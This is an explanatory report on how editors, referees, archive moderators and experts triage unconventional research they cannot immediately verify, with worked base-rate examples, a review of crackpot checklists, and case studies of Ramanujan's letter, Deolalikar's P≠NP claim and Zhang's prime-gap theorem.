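# How experts triage unconventional research they cannot immediately verify

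## What is research triage, and why can experts not simply check the work?

Research triage is deciding how much attention a piece of work gets before anyone has checked whether it is correct or valuable. Journal editors do this when they choose which manuscripts to send to referees (also called reviewers), the experts who read a submission and advise on whether to accept it. Grant panels and conference committees also do it, as do the moderators of preprint archives, the public servers where researchers post papers before any review. A mathematician who spends two minutes on a stranger's emailed proof of a famous conjecture is doing an informal version of the same thing. Verification is the separate job of finding out whether a claim holds, for example by going through a proof step by step or repeating an experiment.

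The phrase "peer review" covers both triage and checking, but some top mathematics journals separate the two. They first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, and only papers that get a favourable answer go on to a full review, which mainly checks correctness (Greiffenhagen, 2023). A journal can therefore reject a paper before anyone has looked for mistakes in it.

Elsewhere the boundary is less clear, and much of what is called refereeing looks more like triage. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks each reviewer for a confidence score from 1 to 5. The descriptions of scores 1, 2 and 3 all include "Math/other details were not carefully checked", though a reviewer who gives a 3 is still "fairly confident". Reviewers also don't have to open the supplementary material, where authors put their data and code.

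### Three obstacles to checking

In this report, work is unverifiable when the person judging it lacks the time, skill or evidence to establish whether it is correct or valuable. This depends on the evaluator's situation as much as on the work, so a specialist with a month to spend may be able to settle a question that an editor could not settle in an afternoon.

Sometimes checking is possible but slow. A long proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but someone able to follow it has to find the hours. Publication times give a rough idea of how much longer this takes than a first judgment. At the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, the median first decision comes after 38 days, while submission to acceptance takes 265, according to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025). The computer science journal TheoretiCS reviews papers in two phases, and its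 editors expect to accept whatever passes Phase 1. In 2024, a Phase 1 decision took 76 days on average and a final decision 230. These intervals overstate the time spent checking because they include weeks when a manuscript sat in an inbox or was back with its authors.

Another obstacle is missing evidence. A referee cannot tell from reading a paper whether its experiment would come out the same way in another laboratory; somebody has to run it again. Desmond (2024) notes in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era* that referees typically have no means of detecting outright fraud and must assume that the author is basically trustworthy.

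The value of some work becomes clear only through later use. A new concept or theory may contain no errors and still lead nowhere. NeurIPS has a category for high-risk ideas with preliminary results, and it reminds the people running its reviews that a new approach cannot match the best existing results at the start. Mathematics has this problem too, despite its proofs. Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) describes publication as often only the first step towards acceptance, which comes when a result holds up over time and other mathematicians use it.

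The obstacles need different remedies. More referees or faster tools shorten the wait for a proof check, but they help much less with a replication that nobody has funded, and hardly at all with a theory whose applications are ten years away.

### From submission to decision

Authors do the first screening. Submitting takes effort, and a rejection sets them back months, so they hold back papers they expect to fail. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model an author as submitting when the reward from publication, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the burden of submitting. If publication is worth five times that burden, everyone who rates their chances above one in five submits. Making submission easier or reviewing more erratic draws in weaker papers.

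A moderator or an editor then screens each submission. Archive moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the field. They check whether a submission has the form of a scholarly paper and would interest the community, and they may decline it for lack of originality or significance, but they do not referee it. A journal editor either sends the manuscript to referees or rejects it without their review, which is called a desk rejection. At the *International Journal of Public Health*, three chief editors take monthly turns making this decision, normally alone. In *Desk Rejection Decisions*, Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2026) list poor fit with the journal, flawed methods and too little novelty as the usual grounds, and concede that the journal's editors have no objective definition of any of them.

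The editor next tries to find referees. Künzli and colleagues report that their journal approaches 20 to 40 scientists, on average, to secure two reviews. According to the *publication process* of PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, reviewers have around two weeks to comment before an editor decides. Large conferences add layers of oversight. At NeurIPS, an area chair decides whether to accept a paper based on several reviews and the authors' reply, and a senior area chair compares those decisions across area chairs. NeurIPS also tells area chairs in its handbook to correct for bias in the reviews, on the grounds that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't".

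Each stage takes more time per paper than the one before. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, allows six minutes to judge the gist of a paper and two hours for a full review. At those rates, one person would need 100 hours to judge the gists of 1,000 submissions and 2,000 hours to review them all in full.

### False rejection and false acceptance

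Triage can fail by turning away sound and important work (a false rejection) or by letting through work that is unsound or empty (a false acceptance). If an editor's ability to tell good work from bad stays the same, being stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and being more lenient does the reverse. Reducing both requires better evidence or a better judge. Factory inspectors face the same trade-off. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) simulated the approval of manufacturing processes from samples of 32 items and found that stricter rules reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, especially for processes close to the threshold.

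Whether it is worse to overrate a weak paper or underrate a strong one depends on what happens after triage. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a test of an AI system that gives manuscripts a first-pass score, treats overrating a weak paper as the dangerous error, since a strong paper with a low score still gets a second look from a human. That is reasonable for such a tool, but *Global Health Action at 15* describes a journal that rejects roughly half its submissions at the desk. Those papers get no second look there, so theِ article asks whether desk rejection loses too many publishable papers.

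Some false rejections happen without anyone judging the paper. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models a journal that receives more papers than its referees can read and rejects the rest unread. Such a rejection carries no information about the paper, but outsiders see only that the paper lacks the journal's approval, so they cannot tell it from one that an expert read and rejected.

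### A worked example

Triage is hard because good submissions are rare among many failures. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 submissions arrive from unknown authors and 5 of them are sound and important. The share of good work, called the base rate, is 0.5%, which is also an editor's chance of finding a good paper by picking one at random.

Now suppose the editor knows a sign that appears in 80% of the good papers and 10% of the rest. It will appear in 4 of the 5 good papers and in about 99.5 of the other 995. Of the 103.5 papers with the sign, 4 are good, which is 3.9%. A paper with the sign is nearly eight times as likely to be good as one picked at random, but about 96 of every 100 papers with the sign are still not worth having.

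The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in good work than in bad. Here that is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 5 to 995 become 40 to 995, which is the same 3.9%. A second sign of equal strength multiplies them by 8 again, to 320 to 995, and the chance rises to about 24%.

That second step is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that one sign doesn't make the other more likely, either among good papers or among the rest. Real signs overlap. Tidy formatting and fluent prose, for instance, often come from the same habits or software. Suppose that among papers with the first sign, 90% of the good ones and 50% of the others also have the second. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then 1.8 instead of 8, and seeing both signs raises the chance that a paper is good to a little under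 7%.

With two independent signs the editor can set the bar in several places. The counts below are averages.

| Rule for reading on | Good papers read (of 5) | Other papers read (of 995) | Share of papers read that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Either sign is enough | 4.8 | 189 | 2.5% |
| Require the first sign | 4 | 99.5 | 3.9% |
| Require both signs | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |

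An editor who requires both signs avoids checking about 985 poor papers but loses nearly two of the five good ones. Even so, crude screening helps a lot when checking capacity is scarce. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) studies a two-stage process in which a low-effort, noisy screen picks the few items that get a resource-intensive check. Without the screen, checks succeed at the base rate. Screening can raise that rate by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of items screened per item checked. Large gains require some items to stand out far from the rest, however. If the scores follow a bell curve, screening ever more papers adds little.

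### When to read on

The editor still has to choose a row of that table, and a simple rule is to read on when the chance that the paper is good, multiplied by the benefit if it is, exceeds the time needed to read it. Suppose a full review takes two hours. At the base rate, the review is worthwhile only if a good paper would be worth more than 400 hours of expert time. After one sign the threshold drops to about 52 hours, and after two to about 8. For a proof that takes 100 hours to check, the threshold after one sign is roughly 2,600 hours. An editor may therefore reasonably read a stranger's short note but not a long proof by the same stranger, even with the same signs in their favour.

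Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, adds the option of trusting a result, which means using it without checking it. Checking is at least as good as ignoring when the chance that the result is correct, times its value if correct, is at least the cost of checking. Checking is at least as good as trusting when the chance that the result is wrong, times the damage it would do if wrong, is at least that cost. If a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one does damage of 2, and a check costs 0.2, readers should ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check the rest. For a journal, Kuhle equates ignoring with desk rejection, trusting with acceptance on reputation, and checking with refereeing.

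As checking takes more effort, the middle band narrows from both sides. In this example, it vanishes when the effort of a check equals two-thirds of the value of a correct result. Experts then leave unknown authors' papers unread and famous authors' papers unchecked. If the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing, outsiders get readers again. Reputation is the only sign of a paper's correctness in the model, which leaves out whatever a reader might learn from six minutes with the paper.

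### Costly signals

Authors know what editors look for, so a sign of quality that anyone can produce soon stops separating good work from bad. Economists since Michael Spence in the 1970s have used the idea of a costly signal, a feature that indicates quality because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. Expense alone does not make a feature a reliable signal. Bergstrom and Gross observe that submission fees tend to select authors whose institutions can pay.

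The best measurement of a signal of effort losing its value comes from outside science. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform where workers bid for short contracts. Before language models, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job. Once language models were in wide use, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, which no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully.

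A finished manuscript used to work a little like a tailored application. It was hard to prepare and so gave a weak signal of effort, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that when ambitious-looking papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more readily, and the editor has to use more reviewer time to tell them apart. In the worked example, once the share of poor papers carrying a sign of quality rises from 10% to 40%, seeing that sign raises the chance that a paper is good from 0.5% to only 1%. When the share reaches 80%, seeing the sign does not change that chance at all.

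### Citations as a stand-in for quality

To evaluate any of these signs, a researcher needs to know which papers were good. Most studies judge this by citations or later publication, because databases record both for thousands of papers. Having experts assess each paper would take as much work as the checking that triage is meant to avoid.

Later publication and citation counts are both imperfect measures. Later publication reflects the judgement of another editor and other referees, who may share the blind spots of the first. Citations depend partly on the editorial decision being evaluated, because, as Desmond notes, a journal's prestige can itself bring a paper more citations. Luck also affects both measures. Fourie cites work by Lusher, Yang and Carrell, who found that working papers released in crowded weeks attract fewer downloads, are less likely to be published in journals, and are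 cited less. A flawed paper can also collect citations from people refuting it. A good paper that its author abandons after a rejection may have no publication or citations to count, so these measures are least able to detect the false rejections that end a paper altogether.

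## What warning signs do experts use when an unknown author makes a large claim?

Scientists who regularly receive unsolicited proofs and theories have written down the signs they use to sort them. The mathematician Underwood Dudley wrote an early account after collecting nearly 200 attempts to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, which Pierre Wantzel proved impossible in 1837. Dudley's essay "What to do when the trisector comes", translated into Czech as *Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (Dudley, 1985), describes the people who try anyway and advises mathematicians on how to answer them.

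*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a half-joking list of 36 warning signs that add points to a theory's score, and a higher score is worse. Park (2003) wrote *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science* for federal judges, whom the Supreme Court had told in 1993 to keep unsupported scientific testimony away from juries. Sean Carroll, also a physicist, wrote *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* for the outsiders themselves, asking them to learn the field, answer the obvious objections and present the claim clearly enough for others to use.

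Carroll's list prompted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to write *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), on how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Aaronson fears becoming known as the reactionary who ignored a new Ramanujan, but he also fears spending his life proofreading the work of crackpots. Two years later he added *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, which covers a single conjecture.

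Most items on these lists concern the argument's content, how the author responds to correction, the author's background, or the presentation.

### Content: does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Aaronson considers checking for this flaw probably the most important test of claimed proofs that P≠NP. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, instead of, say, doubling with each added item.

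Suppose a host must choose guests subject to a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Cara". Computer scientists call this problem 3SAT, and a proof that no program solves it quickly would establish P≠NP. A common kind of failed proof goes like this:

1. With *n* possible guests, there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists.
2. A program must rule out every list that breaks a condition, and each one takes at least one step.
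3. If no list satisfies all the conditions, the program needs at least 2ⁿ steps, so 3SAT has no quick solution.

An expert can test this argument by giving each condition only two options. The resulting problem is 2SAT, which belongs to the easy class P, as MIT News explained in an interview with Aaronson. But the argument's three steps don't depend on the number of options, so they would also prove that 2SAT is slow to solve. The reader therefore knows that the argument contains a mistake before finding it.

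A small case of 2SAT shows where the mistake is. Let the conditions be:

- invite Ann or invite Bob;
- leave out Ann or invite Bob;
- leave out Bob or invite Cara;
- leave out Bob or leave out Cara.

If Ann stays away, the first condition forces the host to invite Bob. If she comes, the second does. So Bob comes either way, but then the third condition requires Cara and the fourth forbids her. This rules out all eight guest lists without checking them one by one, so step 2 is false. With three options per condition, ruling one out still leaves two, and the deductions branch. That may be why 3SAT is hard, but the author would have to prove that no cleverer method avoids the branching, which is the original problem.

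Aaronson was fairly sure that this test had refuted every attempted proof of P≠NP he had seen. A commenter on his ten signs described refereeing an attempted proof that failed it. The author replied that the crucial lemma was true for 3SAT and false for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. This assumes that 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which is what the paper was supposed to prove.

A correct proof cannot have a false consequence, so a paper whose argument would also prove something false is wrong, however common or rare good papers are. Someone who knows which neighbouring problems are easy may need only minutes to apply this test, but an editor from another field may be unable to apply it. A sincere outsider's paper can seem to fail because it leaves something out. If a correct proof about 3SAT uses the third option in each clause only in a lemma on page 40, and never mentions 2SAT,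 a reader who skims it will notice only that it doesn't explain why the argument fails for 2SAT.

### Known obstacles and simple cases

Experts also look for signs that the author knows what stopped everyone else. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and could later reject, without reading them, a paper or two whose claims violated it. Carroll describes a cosmologist who picks up a paper claiming that dark matter is unnecessary and notices a conflict with standard theory. The cosmologist looks in the introduction for a paragraph on why the usual reasoning fails in this case, and throws the paper away if there isn't one. The check takes perhaps a minute. An outsider may have a good answer without knowing that readers expect it in the introduction.

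Trying a claim on simple cases requires less expertise, but one case may not be enough. One of Dudley's trisections, by a university president in 1933, amounts to the formula sin(*A*/3) = sin *A*/(2 + cos *A*). For a right angle, the formula correctly gives 30°. For 60°, it gives about 20.27° instead of 20°, an error too small to notice in most drawings. Dudley therefore sends trisectors a computer printout of their errors at every third degree from 0° to 180°.

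When someone claims that P equals NP, experts can ask for results. In Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he usually asks authors whose algorithm works on small examples to solve hard benchmark problems, break RSA encryption challenges or mine bitcoin.

In physics, Baez gives his largest penalty, 50 points, to a supposedly revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions. Park distrusts effects that are always at the limit of detection and cannot be made stronger. Both tests are reasonable for mature claims but can also flag honest early work, because a new theory may not yet have predictions and a first measurement may be close to the noise.

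### How the author takes correction

Competent researchers make mistakes too, so an author's response to correction can be more informative than the mistake. Baez adds 5 points for each false, vacuous or inconsistent statement that an author keeps despite careful correction.

For example, a commenter under Fortnow's post announced a proof of P≠NP that the proof assistant Coq had checked. Another reader opened the files and found that the main theorem was called "P_not_equal_NP" but stated only "True", which is trivial to prove. When someone else remarked that the files were short, the author replied that the complete version was elsewhere. The reader who found the empty theorem had also cited the wrong result in a separate objection, but corrected the mistake unprompted and gave a new argument. Another commenter suggested that someone other than the author should write the formal statement,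 so that everyone could trust what the computer had checked.

This test takes the most time, because an expert must first find an error and then stay in the conversation. In 1951 an 82-year-old trisector from Detroit sent his constructions to about 100 institutions and individuals, including Einstein, and received more than 60 replies. Dudley once answered a man who had found patterns in the digits of π, and the man sent him twelve long letters over the next three weeks, though Dudley replied to none of them. He also warns against asking for a corrected proof, because each version comes back longer and more complicated, until the mathematician is no longer willing to look for the error.

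Persistence is also an ambiguous sign. Experts sometimes get an objection wrong, and an author who rightly refuses to back down looks much like one who cannot follow the argument. Dudley's method is gentler than testing whether an author will back down. He congratulates the trisector on a good approximation and encloses a table of its errors. An engineer from New Jersey, who had written a book of more than 250 pages, replied that he was content with an approximate solution and would stop.

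### The author's background

Park counts working in isolation as a warning sign, because most modern discoveries build on the work of many scientists. Baez's scoring list adds 10 points if authors begin by saying how long they have worked on the theory, and 10 more if they stress that they worked alone. Caldwell adapted the list for an online discussion group on prime numbers. This version, *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area.

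An author's background should be somewhat informative, because training teaches people what others have already tried, and colleagues catch errors before a paper reaches strangers. Checking a name and affiliation also takes only seconds. The drawback is that outsiders fail this test simply because they are outsiders. One commenter on Carroll's checklist complained that a journal paper with a home address on it struggles to be taken seriously.

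In 2008, Aaronson conceded that an author's identity plays some role, but he kept it off his list because of the danger of elitism. In 2010, he told readers not to consider credentials at all, partly on ethical grounds and partly because considering them had led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics. Credentials can also make incorrect work look credible. The university president's trisection was as wrong as the rest, and another trisector had a certificate from a mathematics professor who had found no error in the work.

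### Presentation

The first of Aaronson's ten signs is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for nearly all their papers. He says this sign catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he gives no data for the figure. Other signs include a long explanation of standard material, talk of deep philosophical implications, and a conclusion that the method "seems to work" in place of the proof promised in the abstract. Baez penalises words in capitals and misspellings of Einstein's name.

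Readers can spot these features in seconds, and there is some reason to expect them to work, since people who read and write papers in a field pick up its habits. But the evidence is weaker than the 60% suggests. If 60% of wrong papers lack TeX and every correct paper uses it, then using TeX has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which would raise the chance that a paper is correct from a base rate of 0.5% to about 1.2%. Some correct papers also lack TeX. Aaronson names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, both known for breakthroughs in quantum computing, as exceptions, and the first commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes.

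A sincere outsider can easily fail on presentation without making a scientific error. In *Automating the Horae*, a study of the preprint archive arXiv, Reyes-Galindo (2016) showed a scientist a paper that used unusual mathematics and that moderators had moved to a less prestigious category. The scientist did not think the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams was the sort that makes physicists suspect one. The scientist explained that physicists have mental pictures like that too, but know to keep them private or explain them very precisely.

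### How good is the evidence for the lists?

The lists come mostly from practitioners' experience. Baez learned to spot the signs while moderating a physics newsgroup, according to the introduction to a reprint, *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. None of the five authors compares how often a sign appears in good papers and in bad ones. Dudley could not have made this comparison for trisections, because all of them are wrong. Baez doesn't explain his weights, which count one comparison with Galileo as much as forty false statements. Adding up the points also treats overlapping signs as separate evidence. For example, someone who never studied physics at a university is likely to lack colleagues, standard terminology and the usual style all at once.

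An individual sign can rest on very little experience. One of Aaronson's eight signs is reliance on descriptive complexity, a branch of logic in which he thought it was easy to fool oneself. When a commenter questioned this, he recalled one earlier failed proof and wasn't sure whether there had been a second. Another commenter, Albert Atserias, called the sign unfair to the field. Aaronson agreed, comparing it to profiling airport passengers, but maintained that it still counted against a paper with other signs of self-deception.

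If nobody reads a stranger's paper, an expert who wrongly ignored it never learns of the mistake. Aaronson says that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later, so people learn whether their heuristics worked. That is plausible for claims that many experts examine.

Some items also penalize authors who really have been treated unfairly. Park lists claims of suppression as a warning sign, and Baez adds 40 points for alleging a conspiracy by the scientific establishment and 20 for emailing him to complain about the index, so an author with a justified grievance is better off not mentioning it. Anyone can also read the lists and write to avoid the warning signs. The commenter with the empty Coq theorem, for example, had gone through Fortnow's three categories of bad proof and explained why the work belonged to none of them.

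Carroll defends such shortcuts by arguing that scientists who gave every hypothesis equal attention would never do anything else, and that crackpots vastly outnumber new Einsteins. Fortnow says that the P versus NP papers he receives never contain new insights. These are good reasons to have some filter, but they don't show that these particular signs are the right ones. A first look also isn't always the main burden. Fortnow normally receives about one claimed proof a month, so spending ten minutes on each would take two hours a year. Authors who write back take up more time, and one sent 41 follow-up emails. A sensible reader could therefore quickly check the content of most papers and be much stricter about correspondence.

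### Automated screening at arXiv

A preprint archive has to screen on a much larger scale. By 2017, arXiv was receiving 500 to 1,000 submissions a day. Its founder, Ginsparg, says in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that moderators usually judge a submission from its title and abstract, and that software flags and holds potentially problematic submissions for them to examine.

Some of this software began as a way to sort papers by subject. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that it uses technical words, such as "black hole" or "superconductivity", to assign each paper to a category. Occasionally a paper fitted no category, and when Ginsparg looked at these papers, he found they were fringe work. He was surprised that a program built to recognise subjects seemed to be detecting quality.

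A second filter ignores technical vocabulary and uses only the most common words in the language. Their frequencies vary with the field and the writer's native language, but papers by people without the usual training still stood out. Ginsparg attributes this to a characteristic style that researchers learn by reading and writing papers in their field. The filter therefore directly measures how far a writer has absorbed the field's style, which makes it useful for finding outsiders but raises the same fairness problem as the human checklists.

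Ginsparg judged that the two filters together could identify unclassifiable papers better than some moderators. Reyes-Galindo gives no error rates for them, and agreement with moderators would be a poor measure of accuracy. Moderators see the subject classifier's results when they decide, and their decisions help update the filters, so a mistake that both share could reinforce itself. Ginsparg mentions one sign that he could compare with later behaviour. Papers whose abstracts promise more than the text delivers have a recognisable download pattern, and later papers by the same submitter tend to attract less activity. He gives no figures for how strong this relationship is.

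arXiv moderators rejected slightly less than 1% of physics submissions between July 2014 and June 2015. They could also move a paper to "general physics", a category that many physicists associate with crackpots. Reyes-Galindo interviewed a physicist, under the pseudonym Sisyphus, who had applied unusual mathematics to theoretical physics for about 35 years and had previously posted papers in the main high-energy theory category without trouble. arXiv rejected a new paper of his, and by his account, one reason it gave was that he had been writing papers of this sort for decades. It offered to post the paper if a mainstream journal published it, and he gave up. After the paper appeared in a conference volume, arXiv accepted it but listed it under general physics.

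## How did these signs perform on famous claims in mathematics?

Mathematicians eventually settle most famous claims, so these signs can be tested against the outcomes. In three of the five cases below, an author few experts had heard of was right or mostly right. In the other two, an author with a better position was wrong.

### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy (1913)

On 16 January 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921) includes the letter. Ramanujan said he had no university education and was "striking out a new path for myself". He said local mathematicians called his results "startling" and could not understand him in his "higher flights". He had read in one of Hardy's books that nobody had a definite expression for the number of primes below a given number, and he claimed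 to have found one with a negligible error. He enclosed pages of theorems without proofs.

The later checklists would count isolation, baffled colleagues and a bold claim about a famous problem against a letter. Ramanujan had already struggled to find readers. An Indian editor returned his first long article more than once before it was fit to publish. In *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (April 1913), he wrote that he had used his method for eight years without finding anyone to appreciate it.

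Some of his results also looked absurd. In February he told Hardy that, under his theory, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12, and he expected Hardy to direct him to "the lunatic asylum". Positive numbers cannot add up to a negative one, so a hasty reader might have stopped there. But Ramanujan was assigning values to series that have no ordinary total. His notebooks contain, in unusual notation, an equation that does this for the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …:

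ζ(1 − s) = 2(2π)⁻ˢ cos(πs/2) Γ(s) ζ(s)

The series has a total only when s is greater than 1, and the equation extends ζ to other values. At s = 2, Γ(2) = 1 and ζ(2) = π²/6, so the right-hand side is 2/(4π²) × (−1) × π²/6, or −1/12. The left-hand side is ζ(−1), and putting s = −1 into the original series gives 1 + 2 + 3 + ….

Hardy described how he had judged the theorems in a 1936 lecture, which became the first chapter of Hardy's *Ramanujan* (1940). He began by looking for anything he recognised, and found this:

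∫₀ᵃ e^(−x²) dx = √π/2 − e^(−a²)/(2a + 1/(a + 2/(2a + 3/(a + …))))

Laplace had discovered this formula and Jacobi had first proved it. Hardy thought he could prove two of the other integrals himself, and did, though with more trouble than he expected. Several infinite series were harder than they looked, and he suspected that Ramanujan had more general theorems that he was keeping to himself. Then came formulas like this one:

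1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Hardy had never seen anything like this formula, and wrote that it and two related ones "defeated me completely". He concluded that they had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". A reader can test this one with a calculator. Both sides come to 0.998136 to six decimal places, though the calculation does not explain why they should be equal.

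Hardy used the results he could check as a sample of Ramanujan's reliability, and on that basis trusted the ones he could not. He also considered fraud, but decided that "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". He was arguing from base rates, since an unknown genius was very unlikely, but a hoaxer able to write these formulas was even less likely.

The argument was better evidence of Ramanujan's ability than of the truth of each theorem, so Hardy had good reason to keep reading but still needed proofs. Hardy's lecture lists fifteen formulas as a fair sample of the letters. One is false and another is misleading as stated. Ramanujan's formulas for counting primes, the subject he had opened with, were also much less accurate than he believed. Yet the false formula led to his joint work with Hardy on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

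According to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, the letter reached Hardy around 31 January. In a second-hand account from IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Hardy discussed it after dinner with his colleague J. E. Littlewood and decided before midnight that the writer was a genius. Proofs took much longer. By 1936, Hardy could report that mathematicians had verified the other thirteen formulas, and that L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson had proved the ones he could not.

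### Deolalikar's claim that P ≠ NP (2010)

Vinay Deolalikar, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories and had published on related questions, found readers much more easily. According to *Has the "P not NP" problem been solved?* (2010), he told colleagues on 6 August 2010 that he had settled the P versus NP problem. Within hours Stephen Cook, who first formulated the problem, called the paper "a relatively serious claim". Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* reports that a blogger posted the paper that evening, and about a dozen leading researchers put aside their other projects for the next week to examine it.

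The paper was about 100 pages long and combined logic with ideas from statistical physics, which interested many complexity theorists. In *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*, Lipton (2010) called it serious after only a glance and was hopeful about it. Aaronson staked $200,000 against the proof before anyone had found the flaw. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, he recounts a colleague's objection that the bet drew attention to snap judgements instead of technical evaluation. He later apologised for betting before giving his reasons.

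The content test that exposed the gap worked like the 2SAT test but used XORSAT, another easy relative of 3SAT. Deolalikar's paper dealt with k-SAT, which gives each condition *k* options instead of three. XORSAT requires an odd number of the options to hold, instead of at least one. Suppose a host must invite an odd number of people from Ann, Bob and Cara, and also an odd number from Bob, Cara and Dan. The two odd numbers add up to an even number, and that sum counts Bob and Cara twice, so the host must invite both Ann and Dan or neither. A computer can keep combining conditions this way to remove unknowns without trying every guest list, so XORSAT is in P.

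Deolalikar tried to use the structure of k-SAT's solution sets, including how the solutions cluster, to show that k-SAT is hard. But XORSAT can have solution sets with the same structure, so an argument based on that structure alone would wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard too. Deolalikar had promised to explain the difference, but Lipton (2010), in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old*, found no convincing explanation in Deolalikar's paper.

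Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, found a version of the same objection within k-SAT itself. A simplified form goes like this:

1. Take a puzzle that has a solution, and pick one solution.
2. For each guest whom that solution invites, swap "invite" and "leave out" everywhere in the conditions.
3. The new puzzle's solutions are a mirror image of the old ones, with the same distances and clusters.
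4. Inviting nobody now solves the puzzle, so a program that tries the empty list first finishes immediately.

The structure of the solutions is the same before and after the swap, so it cannot be what makes the original puzzle hard.

The mathematician Terence Tao compared Deolalikar's paper to a blueprint for a revolutionary car that, on inspection, would run just as well on tap water. He likened Deolalikar's reply to saying that "everyone knows that cars can't run on water".

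Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic that Deolalikar was using, found a separate mistake. In a letter published on 12 August in Lipton's *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010), he pointed out that Deolalikar had restricted his logical language so much that it no longer described every problem in P. Even if the rest of the argument had worked, it would have separated k-SAT only from a smaller class of easy problems. Aaronson had guessed that the mistake would be of this kind, and admitted being "almost embarrassed" by how little understanding the guess had required.

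The paper's presentation also had useful warning signs. The paper lacked the usual sequence of lemmas, theorems and proofs, and never precisely defined one of its central notions. Tao thought Deolalikar would probably have found the problem before sharing the paper if he had written down the definition. A missing definition is much better evidence of a problem than an unusual font, because readers need the definition to check the argument.

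Deolalikar stood by his claim, revised the paper several times and promised to answer the objections in a journal version. When critics attacked one component, he said the proof didn't need it. By 15 August he still had not addressed Immerman's main point, and most of the experts discussing the paper had concluded that even major changes would not fix the proof. P versus NP remains open as of December 2026.

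The experts reached their verdict in about nine days, but it took a lot of work. If twelve researchers each spent 40 hours on the paper, they spent 480 hours in total. Aaronson warned that the field could not repeat such an effort if claims at this level started arriving several times a year.

### Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes (2013)

Yitang Zhang was in his fifties and teaching at the University of New Hampshire when he sent a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field. He claimed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The average gap between primes grows as the numbers get larger, so it was far from obvious that any fixed limit would hold for infinitely many pairs. The twin prime conjecture is the stronger claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2.

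"Nobody knew him," Peter Sarnak recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*. But Zhang's paper did not read like the usual grand claim from an obscure author. Klarreich (2013), in *Prime Gap*, writes that the editors fast-tracked it because of its "crystalline clarity" and its command of current research.

Specialists also knew where a proof was likely to come from. Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that a fixed limit would follow from a slightly stronger version of an existing theorem. That theorem concerns the remainders when primes are divided by a number *d*. For example, large primes divided by 10 leave remainders of 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. For primes up to *x*, the theorem guarantees this evenness, on average, for values of *d* up to roughly √*x*. Goldston and his colleagues needed the same guarantee for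 values a little beyond √*x*.

Researchers had passed that point in the 1980s, but only when the remainder stayed the same as *d* changed. The new method needed remainders that varied with *d*. Zhang used the fact that they vary in a regular way, and added several ideas of his own. An expert could therefore see early on that he was working on the missing step, but would have to check the proof line by line to know whether he had completed it.

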